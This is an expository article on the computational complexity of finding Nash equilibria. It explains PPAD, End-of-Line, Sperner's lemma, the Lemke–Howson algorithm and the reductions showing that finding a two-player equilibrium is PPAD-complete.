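# PPAD, PLS and the difficulty of reaching equilibrium in multi-agent learning

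## Games, equilibria and search problems that always have an answer

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player in a game such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Game theory's standard prediction is that self-interested players will play one, and researchers who train several AI agents together often want training to reach one. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. Computer scientists have since placed the task of finding one in a family of problems where every input has an answer but nobody knows a fast way to find it. The two classes in that family that matter most for games are PPAD and PLS. PPAD contains the search for an equilibrium in which players may randomise, and PLS contains the search for an equilibrium without randomness in games where a single score tracks every player's incentives. Both classes bear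 on whether agents that learn by playing one another will reach an equilibrium in a reasonable time.

### One game, three equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Everyone chooses at once. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards an intersection from different streets, and each can stop or go. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, give it these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

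| | stop | go |
|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **go** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver stops, a driver gets 5 by going and 4 by stopping, and if the other driver goes, she gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going. So there are two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other stops. These are pure equilibria, meaning that each player picks a single action with certainty. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium.

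Chicken has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's actions. Suppose the column driver stops with probability q. The row driver then expects 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q from stopping and 5q from going. A player will randomise between two actions only if they have the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would do better by always choosing the better one. Setting 1 + 3q = 5q gives q = 1/2, and by symmetry the row driver also stops half the time. Each driver's expected payoff is 2.5, and they crash in one round out of four. The row driver's payoffs determine the column driver's probabilities, and vice versa.

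In general, write xᵢ for player i's mixed strategy, x₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff when all of them randomise independently. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy x′ᵢ,

uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies, when payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1. If both drivers stop with probability 0.6, each expects a payoff of 2.88, and a driver who switched to always going would expect 3. Dividing the gain of 0.12 by the payoff range of 5 gives 0.024, so this pair of strategies is a 0.024-approximate equilibrium.

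The relaxation is partly necessary. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, but three-player games may not. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) solved a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium includes a betting probability of (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308, which is irrational and so cannot be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal. An approximate equilibrium in this sense limits how much any player could gain by changing strategy, but Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou warn in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that it may be far from any exact equilibrium.

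Equilibrium is a desirable end point for learning agents mainly because their joint behaviour is then predictable and stable, since no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The outcome may still be bad. In the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect, and in the version that Daskalakis and colleagues print, each receives −4 when both would have received 0 by cooperating. Some games, such as chicken, also have several equilibria, and the payoffs do not settle which one to expect. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, suggests that this may be a worse problem for the concept than its computational difficulty. But that difficulty does count against equilibrium as a prediction. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden quote a remark by the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the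 market." A fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium, however, does not show that players would reach one by themselves, because the algorithm may not resemble the way they make decisions.

### Nash's theorem and what it leaves out

Nash's theorem is that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Nash's first proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), takes about a page and uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. His 1951 proof uses Brouwer's simpler theorem that a continuous map from a solid region, such as a ball or a cube, into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

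To apply Brouwer's theorem, Nash built a map that nudges every player towards actions that would have paid better. Let gᵢ(a) be the amount player i would gain by switching entirely to action a, or zero if it would gain nothing. The map replaces the probability pᵢ(a) by

(pᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)).

At an equilibrium all the gains are zero, so the map leaves every probability unchanged. Conversely, suppose the map leaves every probability unchanged. Each player uses at least one action whose payoff is no higher than the player's average, so that action's gain is zero. Its probability stays the same only if the denominator is 1, which requires all of the player's gains to be zero. Since this holds for every player, the strategies form an equilibrium. The fixed points of the map are therefore the equilibria of the game, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one.

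Nash's proof does not show where the fixed point is. Applying the map repeatedly does not find it in general, although the method starts well in chicken. If both drivers stop with probability 0.6, one application of the map (on the payoffs as printed) lowers that probability to about 0.536, closer to the equilibrium value of 0.5. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes the proof as "famously nonconstructive" and notes that the dynamics it uses do not converge to an equilibrium. Nash had already observed that the work needed for a full analysis grows rapidly with the complexity of the game.

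### Why NP-completeness does not fit

Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. Roughgarden shows how linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for two-player games in general.

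Evidence that a problem is hard mostly comes from comparing it with other problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two fast translations. One turns any input of A into an input of B, and the other turns any solution of that B input into a solution of the original A input. Given a reduction, a fast method for B yields a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

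The best-known class is NP, which contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. The classic NP-complete problem is satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make it true, or to report that none exist. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

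Finding a Nash equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-complete, though it looks like an obvious candidate. Daskalakis and colleagues credit the argument to Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose satisfiability reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. The reduction would translate each formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game back into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict "no solution". Because every game has an equilibrium, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of its unsatisfiability, namely an equilibrium of the corresponding game. Anyone could check this proof in polynomial time by constructing the game, confirming that the strategies are an equilibrium and translating them back into the verdict. NP would then equal coNP, which complexity theorists regard as almost as unlikely as P = NP.

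The only facts about games that the argument uses are that a solution always exists and is easy to check. When a solution is not guaranteed to exist, NP-hardness (being at least as hard as everything in NP) returns. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows this with a single construction that turns a formula with n variables into a symmetric two-player game. Each player chooses a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause of the formula, or a default action f.

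- Two literals that do not contradict each other pay both players 1.
- Naming a variable pays 2 against a literal of some other variable, but 2 − n against a literal of that same variable.
- Naming a clause pays 2 against a literal outside the clause and 2 − n against a literal inside it.
- The default f pays 1 against anything except itself, and 0 against itself. Any other action played against f pays −2.

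If an assignment satisfies the formula and both players pick uniformly among its n true literals, each earns 1. Deviating to a variable pays (1/n)(2 − n) + ((n − 1)/n)·2 = 1, so it gains nothing. Deviating to a clause pays at most 1, because the assignment makes at least one literal in every clause true. If the assignment left a clause unsatisfied, deviating to that clause would pay 2 and break the equilibrium. The satisfying assignments therefore correspond one for one to equilibria with payoff 1. In the only other equilibrium, both players choose f and earn 0.

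It follows that deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, which Gilboa and Zemel had proved earlier. So is deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a given total payoff or uses a given action. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments. Yet finding *an* equilibrium of these games is trivial, since both players choosing f is always one. The hardness comes only from requiring an extra property that no equilibrium may have.

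### TFNP and the reasons a solution exists

The class TFNP contains search problems that are guaranteed to have a solution. Formally, each problem is a relation R(x, y) between inputs x and solutions y. The relation can be checked in polynomial time, solutions are at most polynomially longer than inputs, and every x has at least one y. Factoring a whole number into primes and finding an equilibrium of a two-player game are both in TFNP.

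A complete problem for TFNP would play the role that satisfiability plays for NP, but Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs of Existence*, thought it unlikely that one exists. A program that checks solutions defines a TFNP problem only if all of its infinitely many inputs have solutions, and no general procedure can determine this from the program. Classes that depend on a promise that cannot be checked this way seem not to have complete problems.

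Papadimitriou got around this by classifying the problems by the mathematical reason that a solution exists. Each has an existence proof, and Daskalakis and colleagues observe that, for the apparently hard problems in the family, the step in the proof that gives no efficient construction is always one of very few simple arguments. One is that, in a finite directed graph where each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, a path that starts at a node with no incoming edge must end, because it cannot loop back. This argument defines PPAD. Another is that a sequence of strict improvements through a finite set of candidates must end, and this one defines PLS.

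Both facts are trivial for a graph small enough to draw. But the graph may have 2ⁿ nodes, with the input being only a short program that computes a node's neighbours. The path still has an end, but walking to it may take exponentially many steps. Describing the graph with a program also removes the need for the promise, because the principle holds for any graph the program describes. Classes defined this way do have complete problems.

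### How to read a completeness result

A proof that a problem is PPAD-complete shows that a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, but it leaves open whether such a method exists. If P equals NP, all of TFNP is easy. Megiddo's argument is also an obstacle to deriving the hardness of any TFNP problem from the assumption that P and NP differ.

Some of the other evidence that TFNP contains hard problems comes from cryptography. A one-way permutation is a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert, and in which every output comes from exactly one input. Inverting it is a TFNP problem, so if such functions exist, TFNP contains hard problems. Roughgarden cites a series of papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from stronger cryptographic assumptions. He also presents a theorem of Hubáček and colleagues that starts from an NP problem that is hard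 on random inputs. About half of those inputs have no solution, so the problem is not in TFNP. The construction groups many related random inputs so that at least one in every group has a solution, and the new problem is to find a solution to any of them. This problem is still hard on average. Roughgarden left the corresponding statement for PPAD as an open question.

PPAD-completeness is also a claim about the worst case. If PPAD is hard, every method is slow on some games, but those games may be unusual, like the ones Conitzer and Sandholm built from formulas. Completeness doesn't show that the game of chicken, or the typical game in a particular application, is hard to solve.

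The cost of computing an equilibrium also depends on the length of the input. A payoff table for n players with m actions each holds n·mⁿ numbers. With two actions each, ten players need 10,240 numbers, and fifty players need about 56 million billion. An algorithm can therefore run in time polynomial in the length of the table and still be useless. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden complain that some multiplayer problems count as easy only "for the wrong reason", because the input is already astronomically long. Games of practical interest usually have a shorter description. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others, using the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. Describing such a game with fifty players and two actions each takes only 9,800 numbers.

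The way a game is described can change how hard it is to find a pure equilibrium. Given the full payoff table, the search is easy because we can check each cell in turn to see whether any player would rather switch. Given a compact description, the same scan takes exponentially many steps. This is true even for potential games, which always have a pure equilibrium, and finding one from a compact description is PLS-complete.

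## PPAD and the search for the other end of a path

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to a single problem about paths, called End-of-Line. Papadimitriou introduced the class in 1994, with the search for Nash equilibria as one of his main examples.

### End-of-Line

The input to End-of-Line describes a directed graph whose vertices are all the strings of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ of them. The description consists of two circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn n input bits into n output bits. For any vertex, the successor circuit S outputs a candidate for the next vertex, and the predecessor circuit P outputs a candidate for the previous one. The graph has an edge from x to a different vertex y exactly when

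S(x) = y and P(y) = x.

Each circuit gives only one output per vertex, so every vertex has at most one outgoing edge and at most one incoming edge. The graph therefore consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The string of n zeros is known from the start to be a source (a vertex with an outgoing edge but no incoming one). The task is to find any other source, or any sink (a vertex with an incoming edge but no outgoing one).

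Here is an example with three bits. Where a vertex has no neighbour on one side, the circuit outputs the vertex itself.

| x | 000 | 101 | 011 | 110 | 001 | 111 | 010 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S(x)** | 101 | 011 | 110 | 110 | 111 | 111 | 010 | 100 |
| **P(x)** | 000 | 000 | 101 | 011 | 001 | 001 | 010 | 100 |

There is an edge from 000 to 101 because S(000) = 101 and P(101) = 000. Applying the same test to the whole table gives the path 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, a second path 001 → 111, and two isolated vertices, 010 and 100. The valid answers are 110, 001 and 111. Checking an answer takes a few circuit evaluations. For example, no edge leaves 111 because S(111) = 111, and an edge enters it from 001 because P(111) = 001 and S(001) = 111.

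With three bits, we can just follow the path from 000. With n = 100, the path may pass through most of the 2¹⁰⁰ vertices. A computer taking a billion steps a second could need 40 trillion years to reach the end, even though the two circuits might contain only a few thousand gates. A fast method would have to get information from the circuits other than the next step.

In the example, End-of-Line accepts 001 and 111 although neither is on the path from 000. Requiring the end of that particular path makes the problem much harder. Savani calls this version "other end of this line" in *The Computational Complexity of finding Game-Theoretic Solutions*, and Papadimitriou proved that it is as hard as anything in PSPACE. This class contains all of NP and consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

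His proof relies on Bennett's result that a reversible machine can carry out any computation that fits in polynomial memory. Each state of such a machine has at most one predecessor and at most one successor, so if we treat the states as vertices, the computation is a path from the initial state to a halted state that contains the answer. Finding the machine's output requires finding the end of that particular path, because the graph also contains paths through states that the machine never reaches from its initial state, and these may end in a wrong answer.

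PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument" on a directed graph. The parity argument is that in any finite graph, the number of vertices with an odd number of edges is even. Papadimitriou illustrates it with chess. If you have played an odd number of games, somebody else has too. To find such a person, you could have all players pair up their games, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, which leaves your last game without a partner. You visit your opponent in that game, then that person's opponent in the game paired with it, and continue until you reach another unpaired game. The search always ends, but it could take as many steps as there have been games of chess. Because the edges in this example have no direction, the problem belongs to a class called PPA, which contains PPAD. Nobody knows whether the two classes are equal.

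### Sperner's lemma

The proof of Sperner's lemma, a result about coloured grids, follows a path of this kind. Take a square grid of points, cut each small square into two triangles along a diagonal, and colour every point red, yellow or blue. The left column must contain no blue, the bottom row no red, and the top row and right column no yellow. By the lemma, at least one small triangle then has a corner of each colour.

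Farina's *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* starts the proof by adding a border of extra points around the grid. The border is red on the left, yellow along the bottom (including the left-hand corner), and blue along the top and right. Because of the colouring rules, it creates no new three-coloured triangles.

We can treat each triangle as a room, with a door in any side that joins a red point to a yellow one. A room with all three colours has exactly one door. A room with both red and yellow corners but no third colour has exactly two. All other rooms have none. The outer wall has a single door, at the bottom of the left side.

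We enter through that door. If the room's third corner is blue, we have found a three-coloured triangle. If not, the room has exactly one other door, so we go through it and do the same in the next room. The walk can never return to a room, because the first room it re-entered would need a third door. It cannot leave the building, because the only door in the outer wall is the one we came in by. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk must stop, and it can stop only in a room with all three colours.

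We always pass through a door with red on our left and yellow on our right. Someone in the middle of a path can therefore tell which way is forward from the nearest door, so the graph is directed. Finding the next or previous room requires only the colours of a few nearby points, so small circuits can do it. The known source is the space outside the outer door, and every other end of a path is a three-coloured triangle, which makes this an End-of-Line problem. The path from outside ends at one such triangle, and every other path has one at each end, so the number of these triangles is odd.

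### From colours to fixed points

Suppose f is a continuous map from the unit square into itself, and we want a point that f does not move. We colour a grid point blue if f moves it left, red if f moves it down but not left, and yellow if f moves it neither left nor down. A yellow point on the right edge cannot move right, so it does not move sideways, and we recolour it blue. Likewise, we recolour yellow points on the top edge red. Because f keeps every point inside the square, it cannot move a point on the left edge left or a point on the bottom edge down. The colouring therefore obeys Sperner's rules, and a three-coloured triangle exists.

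Suppose the triangle is small enough that its corners are at most δ apart in each coordinate and their images under f are at most ε apart. The sideways movement is zero or to the right at the yellow corner, and zero or to the left at the blue corner. The movement can change by at most ε + δ between these two corners, so f moves the yellow corner sideways by at most ε + δ. Comparing yellow with red gives the same limit for vertical movement, so the yellow corner is an approximate fixed point. Finer and finer grids give a sequence of such points, and a subsequence converges to an exact fixed point, which proves Brouwer's theorem for the square.

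The grid may need to be enormous. If f never increases the distance between two points, a grid with spacing 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a point that f moves by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Specifying that spacing takes about 50 bits, but the grid has 2¹⁰⁰ squares, so the walk may be about as long as the one in the 100-bit example. Papadimitriou extends the argument to higher dimensions by adding one colour for each extra dimension, and shows that Sperner's and Brouwer's problems both lie in PPAD.

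### Approximate Nash equilibria are in PPAD

The fixed points of Nash's map are the equilibria of a game, so the same method finds approximate equilibria. In the game of chicken, let p be the probability that the row driver stops and q the probability that the column driver stops. Nash's map raises p when q is below 1/2 and lowers it when q is above, unless p is already at its limit, and it changes q in the same way, depending on p. A very coarse grid has these colours:

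| | p = 0 | p = 1/3 | p = 2/3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **q = 1** | red | blue | blue | blue |
| **q = 2/3** | yellow | blue | blue | blue |
| **q = 1/3** | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| **q = 0** | yellow | yellow | yellow | blue |

Three triangles are three-coloured, one for each equilibrium. One is in the top-left corner, where the row driver goes and the column driver stops, and another is in the bottom-right corner, where they do the reverse. The third is in the central square, around the mixed equilibrium at p = q = 1/2. The walk from outside goes up the left edge and ends in the top-left corner. The other two triangles are the ends of a separate path, like 001 and 111 in the 3-bit example.

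Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD for any fixed number of players; Papadimitriou had already shown it for two. They cover the space of mixed strategies with a grid in which probabilities go up in steps of 1/d, and divide the space into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. They label each grid point with one action, chosen from all the players' actions that have positive probability there. The chosen action is the one whose probability Nash's map lowers the most (or raises the least). A rule due to van der Laan and Talman leads from each simplex to the next along a path, and it also works in reverse. Every end of a path, apart from the known start, is a simplex whose corner labels include all of some player's actions.

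To see why such a simplex is near an equilibrium, call that player Ann. A player's probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest change at any point is never an increase. Each of Ann's actions labels some corner, and its probability does not rise there. The corners are close together and the map is continuous, so none of her probabilities can rise much anywhere in the simplex. Because they add up to 1, none can fall much either. The labels mark the smallest change among all the players' actions, so the other players' probabilities can't fall much, and therefore can't rise much. Nash's map therefore barely moves any point in the simplex.

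Daskalakis and colleagues show that a point the map barely moves is an approximate equilibrium, with some loss of accuracy. If the map changes every probability by at most ε′, no player can gain more than roughly a constant times √ε′ by switching strategy, where the constant depends on the game. For two players with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, their formulas give d as about 25 million if no player is to gain more than 0.01. Writing d takes only 25 bits, and each further decimal place of accuracy adds about seven, so the circuits stay small even though the grid grows exponentially.

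So computing an approximate equilibrium is no harder than End-of-Line. The proof that it is no easier came in 2006.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

For two players there is a more direct walk, which ends at an exact equilibrium. Lemke and Howson published it in 1964, and Savani names it as the main motivation for PPAD. von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, demonstrates it on a game in which the row player has actions 1, 2 and 3 and the column player has actions 4 and 5. The row player's payoff comes first:

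| | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **2** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **3** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

The algorithm labels each strategy with the actions that the player does not use and the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. For example, if the row player always plays 2, that strategy has labels 1 and 3 because the player does not use those actions, and label 5 because the column player's best response is 5. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when together they have all five labels, because a missing label means that a player is using an action that is not a best response.

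The walk starts from an artificial position in which neither player uses any action. All five labels are therefore present, but the position is not a real equilibrium. We then pick one label, here 2, that is allowed to go missing.

| Step | Row player (1, 2, 3) | Column player (4, 5) | Label dropped | Label gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | nothing | | |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | nothing | 2 | 5 |
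| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (0, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (1/3, 2/3) | 4 | 2 |

In the first step, the row player starts playing action 2, which makes action 5 the column player's best response. Both players' strategies now have label 5, so the column player drops it by starting to play action 5. The row player's best response to that is action 3. Label 3 is now the duplicate, so the row player shifts probability from action 2 to action 3, stopping when the column player's two actions both have a payoff of 2.4. This adds label 4, which the column player already had, so the column player mixes in action 4 until the row player's actions 2 and 3 both have a payoff of 4. This restores label 2, so all five labels are present and the walk has reached an equilibrium.

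Each step is forced. At the end of a step, the row player's strategy has three labels and the column player's has two. If label 2 is missing, only four different labels appear among these five, so exactly one appears twice. Dropping the duplicate from one player's strategy continues the walk, while dropping it from the other's undoes the previous step. Every such position therefore has exactly two neighbours, whereas an equilibrium has only one, reached by dropping label 2. This argument requires the game to be nondegenerate, meaning that no strategy has more pure best responses than actions it uses, but a standard way of breaking ties extends the algorithm to degenerate games.

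The game has two more equilibria. In the first, the row player always plays 1 and the column player always plays 4. In the second, the row player plays (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the column player plays (2/3, 1/3). Dropping label 2 at the first equilibrium leads to the second in two steps, so the remaining equilibria are again the ends of a separate path. It follows that a nondegenerate two-player game always has an odd number of equilibria. Von Stengel also proves that the paths have a direction, which places the problem in PPAD as well as in PPA.

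### Games on which every path is exponentially long

The example took four steps, and Daskalakis and colleagues describe the algorithm as apparently efficient in practice. But Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, constructed games on which the algorithm takes exponentially many steps. Its only free choice is which label to drop first, and in these games every choice leads to a long path.

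In their main construction, both players have d actions, where d is even, and the only equilibrium uses all of them. The paths in each game contain copies of paths from smaller games in the family, so their lengths grow like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The longest path takes 4 steps when d = 2, 20 when d = 4 and 88 when d = 6, each one less than a Fibonacci number. With the best choice of first label, the path takes only 4, 10, 16, 42, 68 and 178 steps for even d from 2 to 12, but its length still grows roughly like 1.43ᵈ. With 100 actions per player, the shortest path has more than 10¹⁶ steps.

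These games are easy to solve by another method, support enumeration, which guesses which actions each player uses and then solves linear equations for the probabilities. An obvious first guess is that both players use all their actions, and in these games it is correct. Savani and von Stengel therefore built a second family, in which the column player has 2d actions and uses exactly d of them in any equilibrium. The fraction of possible sets of d actions that work is only about 1.44 × 0.6ᵈ. If we shuffle the columns at random, support enumeration has to try about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ sets on average, and the Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long.

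Even so, someone who knows how these games are constructed, but not how the columns were shuffled, can find an equilibrium in 2d + 1 steps. The games are hard for two general methods, but they don't rule out a third that reaches an equilibrium without following the path. The case against such a shortcut comes from the proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

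## Why computing a mixed Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete

Nash proved that equilibria exist by turning any game into a continuous function whose fixed points are the game's equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard by turning functions into games. From any End-of-Line input, they construct a function whose fixed points mark the ends of paths, and then a game whose approximate equilibria lie close to those fixed points. Both steps take polynomial time, so they reduce End-of-Line to finding an equilibrium. The proof first circulated as a report in September 2005 and appeared at a conference in 2006.

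### From paths to a function on a cube

The function moves the points of a three-dimensional cube. We cut the cube into a grid of tiny cubes and give each one a colour, which determines how the function moves its centre:

| Colour | Movement |
|---|---|
| **1** | (α, 0, 0) |
| **2** | (0, α, 0) |
| **3** | (0, 0, α) |
| **0** | (−α, −α, −α) |

The distance α is much smaller than the side of a tiny cube. Between the centres, the function averages the movements of nearby cubes. An average can be zero only if all four colours contribute to it. Without colour 0, nothing moves points backwards, and without colour 1, for example, nothing offsets colour 0's backward movement in the first coordinate. A fixed point can therefore occur only near a place where all four colours meet.

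Most of the cube's interior has colour 0. Daskalakis and colleagues run a thin line through it for each path in the End-of-Line graph and wrap the line in cubes of colours 1, 2 and 3. The wrapping keeps colour 0 away from the line, so the four colours meet only where a line starts or stops. The one exception is the start of the line from the known source, which lies in a corner of the big cube, where the wrapping joins up with cubes of colours 1, 2 and 3 on the outer faces. The third dimension lets lines pass over one another where they would have to cross on a flat square.

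If each vertex of the End-of-Line graph is a 100-bit string, the grid has 2¹⁰⁴ cubes along each side. A small circuit can still compute the colour of any cube. It uses the cube's position to find the few vertices that could have a line passing through it, then uses the successor and predecessor circuits to check whether those vertices have the necessary edges.

### Games that do arithmetic

The game that simulates this function is a graphical game, meaning that each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. There are many players, but each interacts with at most three others. Every player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number. Three players represent the coordinates x, y and z of a point in the cube. The others compute the point's colour and move the point accordingly, one operation at a time. A gadget performs each operation. It is a small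 game in which equilibrium forces one player's probability to equal the correct result.

The addition gadget has two input players, an output player and a mediator. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the two input players and the output player play 1. The output player earns 1 if its action differs from the mediator's and 0 otherwise. The mediator has these payoffs:

| Mediator's action | Mediator's payoff | Expected payoff | Output player's best response |
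|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 for each input player that plays 1 | a + b | 1 |
| **1** | 1 if the output player plays 1 | c | 0 |

Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. If c were 0.8, the mediator would earn more by playing 1. The output player would then always play 0, which contradicts c = 0.8. If c were 0.5, the mediator would play 0 and the output player would always play 1, which contradicts c = 0.5. So c must be 0.7, with the mediator playing each action half the time so that the output player is willing to randomise. If a + b is more than 1, the mediator plays 0 and c is 1, so the gadget computes the smaller of a + b and 1.

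Similar payoffs give other operations. To double a number, for instance, we use a single input player and give the mediator a payoff of 2 instead of 1 when that player plays 1. A gadget doesn't affect its input players' payoffs, so the output of one gadget can serve as the input of another without changing the earlier calculation.

The gadgets still work when the equilibrium is only approximate. The proof uses well-supported ε-approximate equilibria, in which every action a player uses with positive probability earns within ε of the best available payoff. In such an equilibrium, the output of the addition gadget is within ε of the correct sum. An ordinary ε-approximate equilibrium is less strict, since it allows a player to use a bad action with small probability. But Daskalakis and colleagues show how to convert an ordinary approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one in polynomial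 time, with some loss of accuracy. In a three-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, a 0.000001-approximate equilibrium yields a well-supported one with an error of about 0.009.

### Fragile comparisons

The circuit that computes colours takes bits as input, so the game must first convert x, y and z to binary. It does this by repeated comparison and subtraction. If x = 0.7, the first bit is 1 because x is greater than 1/2, and subtracting 1/2 leaves 0.2. The second bit is 0 because 0.2 is less than 1/4, and the third is 1 because 0.2 is greater than 1/8.

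A single player can compare two numbers a and b. We set its expected payoff to a for playing 0 and b for playing 1, so it always plays 1 if a < b and 0 if a > b. But if a = b, it may play 1 with any probability.

No choice of payoffs can remove this ambiguity. Suppose a comparator always output 0 in a tie. We could set b to 1 and use another gadget to make a equal to the comparator's output. If a were 1, there would be a tie, so a would have to be 0. If a were less than 1, the comparator would output 1, so a would have to be 1. The game would therefore have no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem.

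The ambiguity matters when a point is on the boundary between two tiny cubes. Suppose both cubes have colour 1. The function moves the point, so the point should not correspond to an equilibrium. But one of the "bits" may have a value such as 0.37, and then the gadgets that simulate the circuit can produce arbitrary outputs too. These outputs might give a movement of zero, creating an equilibrium that does not correspond to the end of a path.

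Daskalakis and colleagues overcome this by repeating the calculation at 41³ = 68,921 points in a grid around (x, y, z) and averaging the movements. The grid is much smaller than one of the coloured cubes, so at most one of its 41 layers in each direction can be too close to a boundary. At most 3 × 41² = 5,043 calculations are therefore unreliable, which leaves at least 63,878 reliable ones.

The last gadgets add the average movement to x, y and z and require the results to equal x, y and z. At equilibrium, the average must therefore be almost zero, which is possible only if all four colours appear among the reliable results. If colour 1 were missing, for example, colour 0 would have to make up less than a fifth of them, or the first coordinate would move too far backwards. Colours 2 and 3 would make up the rest, so one of them would account for more than two-fifths. The net forward movement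 in the corresponding coordinate would then be more than 63,878α/5, or about 12,776α, and the unreliable results could cancel at most 5,043α of it. So all four colours must appear close to (x, y, z), and we can use the first bits of the coordinates to find the end of a path.

### From many players to few

This proves hardness for games with many players who each have two actions. To get a game with few players, we assign the original players to groups and let one new player act for each group. Each new player picks one member of its group and an action for that member. If the new players pick a member and all the neighbours that affect its payoff, the new player acting for that member receives the member's payoff from the original game.

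For this to work, no group may contain two neighbours, or two players who both affect the payoff of a third, because a new player can act for only one member at a time. Each new player must also choose all its members about equally often, or it could ignore those with low payoffs. To ensure this, Daskalakis and colleagues pair up the new players and have each pair play a version of matching pennies. They number the members of every group, and the pursuer in each pair wins a large amount M from the evader if both choose members with the same number. If the pursuer chose one number noticeably less often than the others, the evader would always choose it, and the pursuer would then do better by choosing it too. At equilibrium, both therefore choose among their members almost uniformly.

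The choice between a member's two actions doesn't affect the matching-pennies payoffs, so it depends only on the original payoffs. If a new player chooses a certain member in 1% of rounds and has that member play action 1 in 0.7% of all rounds, the member's probability of playing action 1 in the original game is 0.7% / 1% = 0.7. Calculating every member's probabilities this way gives an equilibrium of the original game.

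When each player has at most three neighbours, ten groups are enough. A game with 1,000 original players becomes a ten-player game with 200 actions each, whose payoff table has about 10²³ cells. The size of the table is still polynomial in the number of original players because the new game always has ten players.

### From four players to two

Daskalakis and colleagues used more efficient reductions in their 2005 report to prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four players. They conjectured that it was also PPAD-complete for three, but believed that two-player games had a polynomial-time algorithm. Within weeks, two groups independently proved the three-player case. Then Chen and Deng (2005), in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players.

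Researchers had good reasons to expect two-player games to be easier. They always have rational equilibria, and their zero-sum case is tractable. The grouping method also seemed to need at least three players, because both inputs of the addition gadget affect the mediator, so all three must be in different groups.

Chen and Deng avoided the grouping step by building the gadgets directly into a two-player game. Daskalakis and colleagues later found a shorter proof that adapts the grouping method. In the addition gadget, the mediator's payoff from playing 0 is the sum of a separate contribution from each input. One new player can act for both inputs, because it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, and the contributions add up on average. This would not work for a gadget that multiplies a by b, because its payoff depends on both inputs at once, but the proof only multiplies by constants.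 One new player can then act for all the players that hold numbers, and the other for all the mediators. With 1,000 original players split evenly, each new player has 1,000 actions and the payoff table has only a million cells.

### Larger errors

In these proofs, ε is exponentially small because the cubes are exponentially small. The proofs therefore don't rule out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which would find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. Such a scheme could still take exponential time on the games the proofs construct, because 1/ε is exponentially large for them.

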